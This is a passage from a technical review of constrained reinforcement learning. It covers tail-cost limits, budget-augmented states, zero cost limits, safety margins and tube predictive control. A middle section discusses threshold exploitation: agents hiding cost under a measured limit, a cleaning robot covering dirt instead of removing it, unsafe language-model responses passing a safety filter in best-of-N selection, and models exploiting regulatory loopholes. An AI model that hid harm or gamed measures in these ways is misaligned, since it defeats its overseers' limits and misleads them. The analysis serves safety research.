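| Ant | 2,656 (1) | −683 (5) | 2,909 (6) | 171 (15) |
| Walker2d | 1,617 (11) | 481 (34) | 1,273 (7) | 551 (54) |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on three tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d. It combines a penalty on predicted tail cost with optimistic exploration, which tries actions that might have high reward and low cost. Neither part was necessary on HalfCheetah and Hopper, where versions that penalised mean cost, or explored without the optimism, were also tail-safe in every run. On Hopper, these versions got higher reward than the full method. Ordinary Lagrangian methods with a stricter training limit were also tail-safe in some single runs.

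On four navigation tasks, however, OQ-SAC, SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian had tail costs between 76 and 475 and returns below 8. The box-pushing task is the clearest example of a misleading average. OQ-SAC had a mean cost of 20 and a tail cost of 204, while SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a tail cost of 76. For both, nearly all of the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes.

### When a safe tail is within reach

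Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a method can control the tail of the cost distribution only if safe, high-return episodes are frequent. All of OQ-SAC's test episodes on HalfCheetah were safe, as were 99.5 per cent on Walker2d. Median returns on both tasks were above 2,900 in the policies they examined. On the level 2 Goal task, safe episodes had almost no return. On Button, only 7 per cent of episodes were safe, though some of these had high returns.

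This mostly restates the result, since a policy whose episodes are nearly all safe will usually be safe even in its most costly episodes. A more useful point is the possible cause, which is that hazards in navigation tasks may lie where the robot has to go, so a penalty on cost also discourages progress, whereas a walking robot can slow down.

The evidence for that cause is weak. At least one method had a safe tail on every locomotion task, and none did on any navigation task, so any other difference between the two kinds of task could explain the results. Most comparisons used three training runs, and the 38 settings with stricter constraints were each run only once.

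Tetteh and Fleming also varied the number of hazards in the level 1 Goal task, with one run per setting. With one, four and eight hazards, return stayed near 27 while tail cost rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With sixteen, return fell to 6.8 and tail cost reached 397. The run with two hazards didn't fit this trend. Its return was −0.4 and its tail cost was 116, although 94 per cent of its episodes were safe. The multiplier was 0.06 throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether a higher one would have made the easier versions safe.

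*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) suggests that overruns can be reduced in navigation tasks. It limits the expected excess, the average amount by which an episode's cost exceeds the budget, counting episodes within budget as zero. On the level 1 Goal task with the Car robot, this brought the expected excess almost to zero with a fairly small loss of return. The same agent with an ordinary limit on mean cost often exceeded the budget, sometimes reaching more than double it.

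Expected excess also bounds the tail. If the expected excess is e, the worst tenth of episodes can average at most 10e above the budget, so with an expected excess of 0.5 and a budget of 25, their average cost is at most 30. The failure of Tetteh and Fleming's four families may therefore be due more to those methods, or their short training, than to navigation.

### Limiting tail cost directly

A limit on tail cost stops a policy from offsetting a few very high-cost episodes with many low-cost ones. OQ-SAC uses critics that each predict 16 quantiles of future cost, and it penalises the average of the highest four. Two actions with the same expected cost can therefore receive different penalties.

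The tail cost is still an average, though. If 99 episodes have zero cost and one has a cost of 250, the tail cost is exactly 25. Training also becomes harder, because only the worst episodes carry much information about the tail. In addition, the critic estimates discounted cost from the current state onwards, while the test measures the undiscounted total over an episode. WCSAC failed on safety in Hopper, where its tail cost was 180, and on performance in Ant, where it was safe but its reward was −683.

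### The remaining budget as part of the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, apply the limit to every episode separately. They give the policy an extra input z, the share of its cost budget that remains. Without discounting,

z₀ = 1 and zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ/d

While z is zero or more, the policy earns its normal reward. Once z is negative, a fixed penalty n replaces the reward at every step. Sootla and colleagues prove that if n is infinite and some policy can avoid the penalty, the best policy stays within budget in every episode with probability one. The errand robot would always choose the slow run, and its reward would fall from 7 to 4.

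In tests on a simulated double pendulum with deterministic dynamics, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, trained with a limit on mean cost, prioritized the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Sauté RL removed this trade-off between starting positions and gave the best overall result. In a Safety Gym navigation task, Sauté RL exceeded the limit in only a few episodes, though it sacrificed the task for safety in a few others. Limiting the average cost of the worst 1 per cent of episodes still left a significant number of violations.

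The extra input lets a policy use its budget without exceeding it. When Sootla and colleagues removed the input in the double pendulum task but kept the penalty, the policy left much of the budget unused and performed worse. The input also lets one policy work with different budgets, since an operator can set the input's starting value after training.

The method creates an abrupt drop in reward at z = 0. Accumulated cost never decreases, so if an episode exceeds its cost budget halfway through, the robot receives the same penalty at every later step, whatever it does. It then has no incentive to avoid further cost, which could produce the kind of long, high-cost episodes that Tetteh and Fleming found in navigation. Raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outliers, but some returned at values of 10,000 and above, probably for numerical reasons.

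Several papers address these weaknesses:

- *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaces the cliff with a bounded charge for each change in the budget. It controls total violation over time, and doesn't aim to keep every episode within budget.
- *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) suggests that Sauté RL struggles in some tasks because the budget doesn't change until the first violation, so it gives no warning. The paper adds a learned estimate of how safe each state is.
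- *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) adjusts the starting budget during training to reduce violations while the policy learns.

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, uses a safety filter that divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left and blocks any action whose predicted cost exceeds the result. The filter lowers this limit in dense or changing traffic. In four simulated driving tasks, the average collision rate was 0.7 per cent with the filter, compared with 8.2 per cent for a learner with no safety mechanism.

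The experiments used a graded cost based on distance to other vehicles. If costs were only 0 or 1, the basic rule would at first block every unsafe action, because a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps gives a starting cap of 0.025. If the robot incurred no cost, the cap would reach 1 when about 25 steps remained, and the filter would then permit unsafe actions until the end of the episode.

### A limit of zero

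*SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2026) sets the cost limit to zero. This turns the limit on average cost into a limit on every episode, because no episode can have a cost below zero to offset one above it.

Setting the cost limit to zero also makes training harder. A multiplier that responds to cost above the limit can then only rise, so a policy that becomes too cautious has little chance of recovering. CPO has a similar problem because, after it finds a policy with zero cost, it rejects any update that raises cost, even if the robot needs to take a few risks to learn the task.

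Safety-biased trust region policy optimisation (SB-TRPO) relaxes this at each update:

1. Estimate the largest reduction in cost that the trust region allows.
2. Require a fraction β of that reduction, normally 0.75.
3. Use the remaining freedom to increase reward, by blending the best step for reward with just enough of the best step for cost.

Setting β to 1 gives CPO. Kanwar and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with 11 other methods, all with a limit of zero, over five runs of 20 million steps. The table shows mean reward, with the share of zero-cost episodes in brackets. All tasks except the two velocity tasks are at level 2.

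| Task | SB-TRPO | SB-TRPO's mean cost | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Push | 0.43 (79%) | 8.0 | −1.6 (77%) | −0.47 (59%) |
| Point, Button | 1.9 (47%) | 15 | −3.2 (76%) | 3.2 (18%) |
| Point, Goal | 2.4 (68%) | 18 | −1.5 (86%) | 2.8 (47%) |
| Car, Push | 0.53 (71%) | 14 | −1.4 (93%) | −0.2 (65%) |
| Car, Circle | 7.5 (99%) | 0.28 | 0.96 (99%) | 8.7 (86%) |
| Car, Goal | 2.1 (66%) | 18 | −0.89 (82%) | 2.6 (45%) |
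| Hopper | 860 (100%) | 0.0003 | 880 (100%) | 890 (58%) |
| Swimmer | 49 (98%) | 0.87 | −3.8 (99%) | 40 (57%) |

SB-TRPO earned a positive reward on every task, while CPO's reward was negative on six. SB-TRPO's cost was nearly zero on Circle, Hopper and Swimmer, but on the other five tasks, between 21 and 53 per cent of its episodes had some cost.

On the Goal task with the Point robot, 32 per cent of episodes incurred all of the cost. The mean across all episodes was 18, so the costly ones averaged about 56 each, and the worst tenth must have averaged at least that much. By the same calculation, the worst tenth averaged more than 25 on all five tasks, although the mean across all episodes was below 25 on each.

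The reward was also modest. On the same Goal task, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 7.9 in Tetteh and Fleming's tests, at a mean cost of 87. In Kanwar and colleagues' tests on Button with the Point robot and Goal with the Car robot, raising β from 0.6 to 0.9 made episodes safer but reduced reward, in a nearly linear tradeoff. They object to positive cost limits partly because such limits mix a safety requirement with a tuning parameter. On tasks where no method reaches zero cost, β seems to take over much of the role of a positive cost limit.

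## Whether agents exploit thresholds

A policy with a cost limit of zero has no allowance to use up, but it can still do harm that the cost function doesn't count. This is threshold exploitation if the harm defeats the purpose of the limit. It can happen without any intention if training or selection favours behaviour that does more harm than its measured cost indicates.

The argument that agents will do this has three premises:

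1. The limit is active, so exceeding it would earn more reward.
2. The optimiser is strong enough to reach the limit.
3. For some behaviour that passes the test, measured cost is lower than real harm.

The first two premises imply only that an agent will operate close to the limit, which is harmless if the limit is in the right place. The agent will exploit the threshold only if the third premise also holds.

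### How well the premises hold

The first premise, that the limit is active, fails on some tasks, such as the two in *CRAX* where even an algorithm that ignored cost stayed within the limit. It also needs rewording, because a successful exploit can make the limit inactive by hiding the policy's cost. The premise should say that the limit would be active for a policy that hid none of its cost.

The best objection to the second premise is that agents may be bad at judging how close they are to a limit. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) stopped five language models at each turn of a task and asked how much more of a budget, such as tokens or money, they would need to finish. The models underestimated more often than they overestimated in all 20 combinations of model and task. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task as feasible more than 70 per cent of the time after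 using 60 per cent of the budget. Such an agent seems more likely to exceed a limit by mistake than to settle just below it.

This objection applies only to agents that have to plan around a limit. PPO-Lagrangian brings costs close to the limit even though its policy network never receives the limit as an input. Sampling many answers and keeping the best one that passes a test doesn't require an agent that is aware of the limit either.

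The third premise is false by construction in most benchmarks, where the cost is the only harm. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, points out that CPO assumes its constraints are correctly specified. Outside a simulator, people may be unable to write the constraint down. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) treats both the cost function and the limit as unknowns to be learned, and anything learned from limited data will contain errors.

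But a designer can sometimes limit real harm without observing it. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) considers a rule that decides who receives a treatment. A person is harmed if their outcome would be good without the treatment and bad with it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, but one outcome can rule out harm. For example, a treated person who did well was not harmed. The method uses this partial information from a randomised experiment to test, for each new person, the hypothesis that treatment would harm them. It treats people only when the evidence against harm is strong enough.

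Jin and Egami prove that their treatment rule harms a new person with probability at most α, a chosen level, even if the model that predicts outcomes is wrong. With α = 0.05 and 1,000 new people, the expected number harmed is at most 50. If the model is accurate, the rule also treats as many people as that limit allows, so its use of the allowance is intended.

The proof requires new people to come from the same population as the people in the experiment. A robot's policy changes which states the robot visits, so the robot can move into states where nobody has checked the cost measure. The guarantee therefore shows that the third premise can fail for a fixed population, but it doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning.

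### What hiding a unit of cost is worth

Hiding a unit of cost has the same effect as loosening the limit by one unit, so the shadow price is also the incentive to hide cost.

Suppose that the one-number robot, with reward 10x − x², can hide z units of cost at an expense of kz². Its measured cost, x − z, must not exceed 3. The robot hides more until the expense of hiding a little more, 2kz, equals the extra reward from driving harder, 10 − 2x. Since x = 3 + z at the limit, this gives

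z = 2/(1 + k)

| Difficulty of hiding, k | Hidden cost | Measured cost | Real cost | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding impossible | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 3 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 3 | 4.6 | 0.8 |

The measured cost is 3 in every row, so it cannot be used to detect the hiding. As hiding gets easier, the real cost approaches 5, the level the robot would choose without a limit, and the shadow price approaches zero. A low shadow price can therefore mean either that a limit restricts the policy very little or that the policy circumvents it.

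In this example the robot always hides some cost, because the penalty for hiding the first small amount is almost zero. If each unit hidden instead carried a fixed penalty, the robot would hide cost only if that penalty were below 4.

### Allowance, error and evasion

A policy at its measured limit may be doing one of three things:

- **Using an allowance as intended.** The measure is accurate enough, and the designer accepts this much cost.
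- **Profiting from measurement error.** The measure reads too low, and the policy earns extra reward as a result, but it doesn't change its behaviour to cause the error.
- **Reshaping behaviour to fall under the measure.** The policy does something that would be pointless if the measure were perfect, such as the hiding in the toy example.

The second and third cases are both threshold exploitation if the uncounted harm defeats the purpose of the limit, but they need different remedies. The designer can estimate a stable error and tighten the limit to compensate. If the policy reshapes its behaviour, however, a tighter limit increases its incentive to hide harm.

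The table shows how three hard examples could fall into each case, depending on the facts.

| Example | Intended allowance | Measurement error | Reshaped behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car's reading is exactly the speed limit | The speedometer is accurate | The speedometer reads 5 per cent low | The car slows down only near speed cameras |
| Contacts are too brief to count | Light touches do no damage, so the designer ignores them | The sensor misses some harmful contacts | The robot learns to strike between sensor readings |
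| Damage appears after the episode ends | The designer has made later events someone else's responsibility | The episode is too short to show all the damage | The robot delays damage until after the last step |

Without further information, the car belongs in the first column, since speed limits are meant to allow driving up to them. Brief contacts are ambiguous until someone compares their durations with the sensor's timing. A policy that has actively moved cost past the end of an episode belongs in the last column.

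In a small experiment by Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, even full access to the agent's actions leaves one of these cases open. A simulated robot had 40 steps to clean up four pieces of dirt and carry them to a bin, one at a time. It earned a point whenever a cell stopped looking dirty to a sensor, so covering dirt with a rug earned as much as picking it up. The trained robot covered two pieces and delivered none. (This exploits a reward sensor rather than a cost limit, but the gap between measure and purpose is the same kind.)

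Osei then added a penalty of 2 for each covering and for still carrying dirt at the last step. The second penalty applies when the robot picks up dirt, and gets credit for it, but never delivers it. In this world, the sensor's points equal deliveries plus penalised events, so capping penalised events at K in every episode would guarantee that deliveries are at least the sensor's points minus K.

The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two pieces, but it ended the episode carrying a third. It may have run out of time. But training discounted later rewards by 5 per cent a step, so a penalty of 2 that is at least 14 steps away counts for less than a point earned now. Discounting can therefore make it worthwhile to postpone a penalty even when it falls within the episode.

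The penalty may not explain all of the improvement, because half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. An earlier version of the program accidentally overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards zero. The final results come from one layout and one run of each trained policy.

### Selecting for errors

Measurement error can let unsafe policies pass a safety test even if the measure has no effect on their behaviour. Suppose ten policies each have a true mean cost of 27 against a limit of 25, and an engineer tests each for 20 episodes, which gives a standard error of 4.5 on the measured mean. Each policy has about a one-in-three chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 98 per cent.

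Learned cost estimates can have a similar bias. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) compared the estimates used in training with average costs over 1,000 episodes. It found that the estimates were too low and that correcting them helped policies stay within a cost limit of 25.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse what happens when a system selects for reward among candidates that have passed an imperfect safety test. Their system answers a prompt in three steps:

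1. Sample N responses from a language model.
2. Score each response with a learned safety model, and discard those that score below a threshold b.
3. Return the remaining response that a learned reward model scores highest, or return nothing if none remain.

Safety hacking occurs when the returned response passes the learned safety test but is unsafe. First, the safety model wrongly admits some unsafe responses, which Wachi and colleagues call contamination. Then the reward model may rank an unsafe response above every safe one, which they call amplification. The language model doesn't adapt to the filter, so safety hacking results from measurement error rather than a change in the model's behaviour.

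### Why more samples can make it worse

For a reward score t, let A(t) be the probability that a single sampled response is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let B(t) be the corresponding probability for an unsafe response. Then, for any t, the probability of safety hacking is at least

(1 − A(t))ᴺ − (1 − A(t) − B(t))ᴺ

The first term is the probability that none of the N samples is an admitted safe response scoring above t. The second is the probability that no admitted response, safe or unsafe, scores above t. The difference is the probability that at least one admitted unsafe response scores above t and no admitted safe one does, so the system must return an unsafe response.

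If t is the highest score that any admitted safe response can get, A(t) is zero and the bound becomes 1 − (1 − B(t))ᴺ. Suppose B(t) is 0.01, so one sample in a hundred is an unsafe response that passes the filter and outscores every safe one. The probability of safety hacking is then at least 0.63 with 100 samples and 0.99 with 500.

Unsafe responses don't have to outscore every possible safe response. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 if there are score thresholds t_N, one for each N, such that

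N · A(t_N) → 0 and N · B(t_N) → ∞

As N grows, the expected number of safe responses above the threshold must shrink to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without bound. This requires unsafe responses to have the heavier upper tail of reward scores. For example, suppose true rewards are bounded and the reward model's errors follow a bell curve in both groups but vary more for unsafe responses. Once N is large enough, the highest-scoring response will almost certainly be unsafe, however rare unsafe responses are and however much better the safe ones really are.

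A low average error doesn't prevent safety hacking. In one construction, the language model has only two possible responses, and the unsafe one appears with probability ε. The safety model gives the unsafe response a score of b, just enough to pass the filter, and the reward model slightly overrates it. The safety model's root-mean-square error is b√ε. With ε = 0.0001 and b = 0.95, this error is less than 0.01, but about 46,000 samples are enough to make safety hacking 99 per cent likely.

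In a simulation with a fixed filter, whether selecting from more samples made the system safer depended on the tails of the reward model's errors. Safe responses that passed the filter made up 39 per cent of samples and had a true reward of 0.8, while unsafe responses that passed made up 1 per cent and had a true reward of 0.2. When the errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 for the safe group and 1.0 for the unsafe group, the rate of safety hacking rose from 2.3 per cent with one sample to 99.96 per cent with 8,192. When the standard deviation was 0.2 for both groups, the rate fell to zero by 32 samples.

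### Safety hacking in language models

In the main experiment, Wachi and colleagues took 714 test prompts from three collections of harmful requests and sampled 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, using a threshold of 0.95. To determine which responses were actually unsafe, they used a separate classifier from HarmBench, one of the three collections. They ranked the same responses with two reward models, Beaver and Skywork.

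The table divides safety hacking into cases where only unsafe responses passed the filter and cases where an unsafe response outscored at least one safe one. Percentages are of the prompts for which the system returned a response. The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Samples | Reward model | Only unsafe responses passed | Unsafe beat safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either | 9.1 | 0 | 9.1 |
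| 256 | Beaver | 1.6 | 11.7 | 13.4 |
| 256 | Skywork | 1.6 | 5.3 | 6.8 |

With one sample, there is nothing to rank, so the middle category starts at zero and some increase is inevitable. Choosing at random among the admitted responses is a fairer baseline. Beaver's rate rose further above that baseline as N grew. With Skywork, taking more samples made the system safer than taking one. Since both reward models ranked the same responses behind the same filter, the difference must come from the ranking.

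The increase with Beaver was much smaller than in the simulation, and with another filter, ShieldGemma, it was even smaller, from 12.1 to 14.8 per cent. But an average over prompts can hide a stronger effect on some of them. If the tail condition holds for a tenth of prompts, the theorem implies that, given enough samples, hacking is nearly certain on those prompts and the overall rate is at least about 10 per cent. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, so some of the apparent hacking may be mislabelling.

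### Limiting amplification

Wachi and colleagues' remedy, constrained pessimistic sampling, doesn't always return the top-scoring response. It first cuts off extreme reward scores, then picks among the admitted responses at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely. A setting β limits how far this choice can depart from an even one. Let κ be the share of admitted responses that are unsafe, and S the range of scores after the cut-off. The probability of safety hacking is then at most

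κ + √(S κ (1 − κ) / β)

This bound doesn't depend on the number of samples, N. In the simulation, κ was 0.025, S was 4 and β was 1, so the bound was about 34 per cent. The measured rate was much lower, between 1.5 and 2.4 per cent for every N. With β = 0.02, which makes selection depend more strongly on the reward model's scores, the measured rate reached 15 per cent at N = 8,192.

The remedy can't remove unsafe responses that the filter has let through, and it may still favour them. It also weakens the reward model's influence when that influence is helpful. With Skywork and 256 samples, the rate of safety hacking was 8.7 per cent with the remedy and 6.8 per cent when taking the top response. An engineer would therefore need to know which group has the heavier tail, and finding out requires more reliable labels than the filter's.

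The theory also covers whole trajectories sampled from a fixed robot policy, but not tree search or other methods that use earlier scores to decide what to try next. Wachi and colleagues suggest these methods might amplify errors more, but didn't test this. Reinforcement learning has the same kind of feedback, because each update makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

### Training that finds loopholes

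Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether that feedback leads a model to loopholes in written rules. They built 72 simulated settings, 32 of them from real regulations that authorities later amended to close loopholes. They removed the amendments and trained a language model to write plans that scored well under the remaining rules. A second model simulated each plan's results. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the program added a rule against it and training continued.

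Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but its plans used 61 per cent of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring rules by 20 delayed the discovery of the first loophole but had little effect on the total number found. A penalty that applies only when a plan breaks a rule does not discourage plans that comply with the rule's wording.

Training probably explains only part of the result. Sampling the same number of plans from the untrained model found 54 per cent of the loopholes. In 20 settings rewritten as invented worlds, sampling found 61 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for training. Some of the real loopholes may also have been described in the model's pretraining data, since all of them were public.

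Liu and colleagues designed their artificial settings using a list of loophole types, which includes behaviour that clusters at or just below a threshold, and taking gains now while deferring the downsides. They don't report separate results for either type, so the experiment supports a general tendency to comply with the wording of rules while defeating their purpose, but doesn't show how often agents target numeric limits.

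### Agents with a numeric limit

There is little direct evidence on how language-model agents treat numeric limits. The closest large test is *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026), a benchmark that put eight models in simulated economic jobs. The models acted through software tools, so a program could compare the number in each action, such as the size of a trade, with a limit taken from a real regulation.

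One of the jobs was managing a portfolio with a cap on position size. Given only a target for returns, two of the eight models exceeded the cap in 92 and 94 per cent of their actions, and two more did so in over 30 per cent. When a user explicitly asked for a trade above the cap, none of the eight made one. This may be because a direct request draws attention to the rule, while a target for returns distracts from it.

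These results show that pressure to perform can lead an agent to break a limit. They don't show threshold exploitation, because an agent that exploited the cap would stay under it. Ling and colleagues counted breaches but didn't measure how close compliant trades came to the cap. The eight models, from Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-5.4, are also older than the strongest models of late 2026.

### Moving the limit

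No published experiment seems to have given agents several different limits and checked whether their behaviour bunches just below each one. Such a test would vary only the limit and keep the task, the reward and the causes of harm the same. The experimenters would also keep an independent record of harm that the agent could not see and that was not used in training or selection.

The one-number robot shows what to look for. The table gives its costs when the limit drops from 3 to 2.

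| Case | Measured cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|
| Intended allowance | 3 → 2 | 3 → 2 |
| Measure reads 20 per cent low | 3 → 2 | 3.75 → 2.5 |
| Robot hides cost, with k = 1 | 3 → 2 | 4 → 3.5 |

Measured cost follows the limit in all three cases, so bunching alone doesn't show exploitation. In Spoor and colleagues' training runs, costs also followed the limit, which is consistent with any of the three. The cases differ in real cost. With a fixed percentage error, real cost falls in the same proportion as measured cost. When the robot hides cost, real cost falls by only 0.5 for each reduction of 1 in measured cost, because a tighter limit makes the robot hide more.

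In a robot task, the measured quantity could be contacts longer than 0.1 seconds, and the independent record could be the total force on the obstacle. The experimenters would retrain the robot with a cut-off of 0.05 seconds. If contacts that had clustered just below 0.1 seconds now clustered just below 0.05, and total force did not fall, the robot would be adjusting its behaviour to the cut-off. If the durations didn't change, the brief contacts would be a by-product of how it moves.

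For a portfolio agent, the limit could apply to direct holdings in one company, while the independent record covers total exposure to that company, including through funds and related assets. An agent that cuts its direct holding when the limit tightens, but makes up the difference through a fund, is reshaping its behaviour. The limits should be unusual numbers, such as 8.3 and 11.7 per cent, because language models may choose round numbers more often anyway, and a cluster of trades at 10 per cent would be hard to interpret if the limit were also 10. Some runs should have no stated limit, to show how large a position the agent takes without one.

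## Safety margins and what they cost

Another common precaution is to set the limit used in training or control inside the real one, so that a small overshoot does no harm. The gap between the two limits is the safety margin. In policy space, a margin m means training with a cost limit of d − m while still judging the policy against d. In state space, it means giving the controller a smaller safe set, for example by requiring h(x) ≥ m instead of h(x) ≥ 0.

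### The price of a margin

A margin m lowers the best attainable reward from R*(d) to R*(d − m). For a small margin, the loss is about λm, where λ is the shadow price. Because the return-cost frontier is concave, the loss is always at least λm.

For the one-number robot, with reward 10x − x² and a limit of 3, the exact price is

R*(3) − R*(3 − m) = 21 − [10(3 − m) − (3 − m)²] = 4m + m²

A margin of 0.5 lowers the reward by 2.25, slightly more than the estimate from the shadow price. For the errand robot, the estimate is exact because the frontier is a straight line. Lowering its limit from 25 to 20 cuts the share of fast runs from 50 to 40 per cent and the reward from 7 to 6.4, a loss of 0.12 for each unit of margin. If the limit isn't active, a margin may not lower the reward at all. With a limit of 6, for example, the one-number robot stops at 5 anyway, so a margin of up to 1 doesn't change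 its reward.

Margins in state space also reduce reward. Suppose a robot's reward on each of 1,000 steps equals its speed in metres per second, and its speed limit is 2.62 metres per second. A margin of 0.1 metres per second lowers its maximum total reward from 2,620 to 2,520, or by about 4 per cent. The loss can also rise abruptly. A robot 70 centimetres wide fits through a one-metre doorway with 15 centimetres to spare on each side, so a margin of 16 centimetres closes that route. Similarly, if the margin on a cost limit exceeds the largest slack that any policy can attain, no policy can satisfy the tightened limit.

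### The policy moves to the stricter limit

With a safety margin m, training enforces the limit d − m in the same way it enforced d, so the policy settles at d − m and the same oscillation or chattering occurs there. The benefit is that the policy may exceed d − m without exceeding d.

In the earlier example of a multiplier that learns too fast (β = 9), the robot started at x = 5, dipped below its limit of 3 and then rebounded to 3.22. With a training limit of 2.7, the swings are slightly larger because the robot starts further from its target, but the rebound peaks at 2.95. This margin of 0.3 reduces reward by 1.29 units once training has settled. The margin doesn't prevent the violation at the start of training, when x is well above both limits.

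A margin also moves chattering away from the limit without making it less frequent. The sampled robot with ten updates a second crossed its limit by up to 3 centimetres with a = 15 and by up to 12 centimetres with a = 25. Margins of 3 and 12 centimetres, respectively, would keep it within the limit, but it would reverse just as often and wear its motors just as much.

A margin also does not reduce the noise amplification that Malik describes, because subtracting a constant from h leaves its derivatives unchanged. It can, however, compensate for a known delay. If smoothing makes a robot's distance reading 10 centimetres too large at its top speed, a 10-centimetre margin covers the error.

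### Ill-conditioning and faulty measures

A stricter limit does not make a log barrier less steep. For the one-number robot with a barrier weight w of 0.01, tightening the limit from 3 to 2.5 raises the curvature at the optimum from 1,606 to about 2,500. This is because the curvature is roughly λ²/w, and the stricter limit raises the shadow price λ from 4 to 5. Increasing the barrier's weight is a better way to get some slack because it lowers the curvature.

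A margin can correct a cost measure that is wrong by a stable amount. If the measure reads 20 per cent low, a limit of 2.4 on measured cost holds real cost to 3. It works much less well if the policy can hide cost. For the robot that hides z units at an expense of kz², a measured limit of L gives a real cost of

L + (5 − L)/(1 + k)

At k = 1, a measured limit of 3 gives a real cost of 4. Reducing the real cost to 3 requires a measured limit of 1, so the engineer needs a margin of 2 to remove an excess of 1. At k = 0.25, the real cost is 4 even when the measured limit is zero.

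### Choosing the size

Suppose mean cost is roughly normally distributed across training runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5. About 95 per cent of runs then have a mean cost no more than 4.1 (1.645 standard deviations) above the average. Keeping 95 per cent of runs under a limit of 25 therefore requires a target of 25 − 4.1 = 20.9. Going by the results of Spoor and colleagues, this margin would reduce reward by about 4 units out of 23 on the Goal task and very little on the circling task.

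This target is right only if several assumptions hold:

- **No bias.** On Ant, PPO-Lagrangian's mean cost was 27.8 with a limit of 25. An engineer who expects the same overshoot should subtract another 2.8 and aim for 18.1.
- **A well-known spread.** If the average and standard deviation come from only five runs, predicting the next run with 95 per cent confidence takes 2.34 standard deviations, and the target falls to 19.2.
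- **A bell curve.** Without any assumption about the shape of the distribution, the guarantee takes 4.36 standard deviations, and the target falls to 14.1.

The same rule fails for single episodes. If their costs have a standard deviation of 40, the rule gives a target of 25 − 66 = −41, which no policy can meet because costs are never negative. The rule is crude here because costs this variable cannot follow a bell curve, and their spread usually shrinks as the mean falls. A mean of 1.25 would guarantee that at most one episode in 20 reaches 25, but it would leave 95 per cent of the allowance unused. Stricter training limits produced safe tails in some of Tetteh and Fleming's locomotion runs. In general, though, a margin on mean cost can't make individual episodes safe, so the designer has to constrain the episodes themselves.

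### Tubes in predictive control

Control engineers usually calculate a margin from a model of what can go wrong. They often want robust safety, which *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) defines as the ability to keep a system within its constraints from any permitted starting state, under any disturbance within a given bound.

A predictive controller plans several steps ahead with a model. The real system won't follow the plan exactly, so a robust version surrounds the plan with a tube that contains every path the assumed errors could produce. It then subtracts the width of the tube from each constraint, which is called constraint tightening.

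*Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) gives a simple formula for the tube of a two-wheeled balancing robot. If δᵢ is the largest possible error after i steps, then

δᵢ₊₁ = 0.815 δᵢ + δ₁

At each step, feedback shrinks the existing error to 81.5 per cent of its size, and a new disturbance adds at most δ₁. The margin is 1.8 times δ₁ at the second step, 3.5 times at the fifth and 4.7 times at the tenth, and it never exceeds 5.4 times. The margin at the tenth step would be 10 times δ₁ if the existing error didn't shrink, and 26 times if that error grew by 20 per cent a step.

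The last case shows why a cautious error model can make a long plan useless. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) notes that margins based on a global Lipschitz bound (the most the model could magnify an error anywhere) can be far too conservative. Its controller instead measures the model's prediction error at each step ahead and sets a separate margin for each step.

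Bongard, Krieger and Lohmann (2026) apply tubes to a simulated racing car in *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis*. Their tube starts narrow and widens along the plan, mostly where the car needs a lot of sideways grip. A tube of constant width would restrict the car even at the first step, where little can have gone wrong yet. They designed their tube for tyre forces that differ from the model by up to 2.5 per cent and disturbances of up to 150 newtons.

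They then tested the controller beyond those bounds on a lap of the Yas Marina Circuit, with 5 per cent changes in the tyre parameters and constant forces of 200 newtons. The car broke its position and acceleration limits without tightening, but stayed within all its limits with tightening, though it drove more slowly where its stability was at risk. They also halved the grip of the rear tyres in part of a corner. The car without tightening spun and didn't recover, while the slower car with tightening recovered.

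The margin also helped the optimiser in its slowest cases. Tightening the constraints raised the median planning time from 1.86 to 2.25 milliseconds but lowered the 99th percentile from 3.81 to 3.46. Bongard and colleagues explain that the ordinary controller often ran into numerical problems at the constraint bounds. A likely reason is that errors carried the car past those bounds, so the next plan started from a state that violated them. A margin can prevent this, though it doesn't reduce the curvature of a barrier.

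### Back-offs for chance constraints

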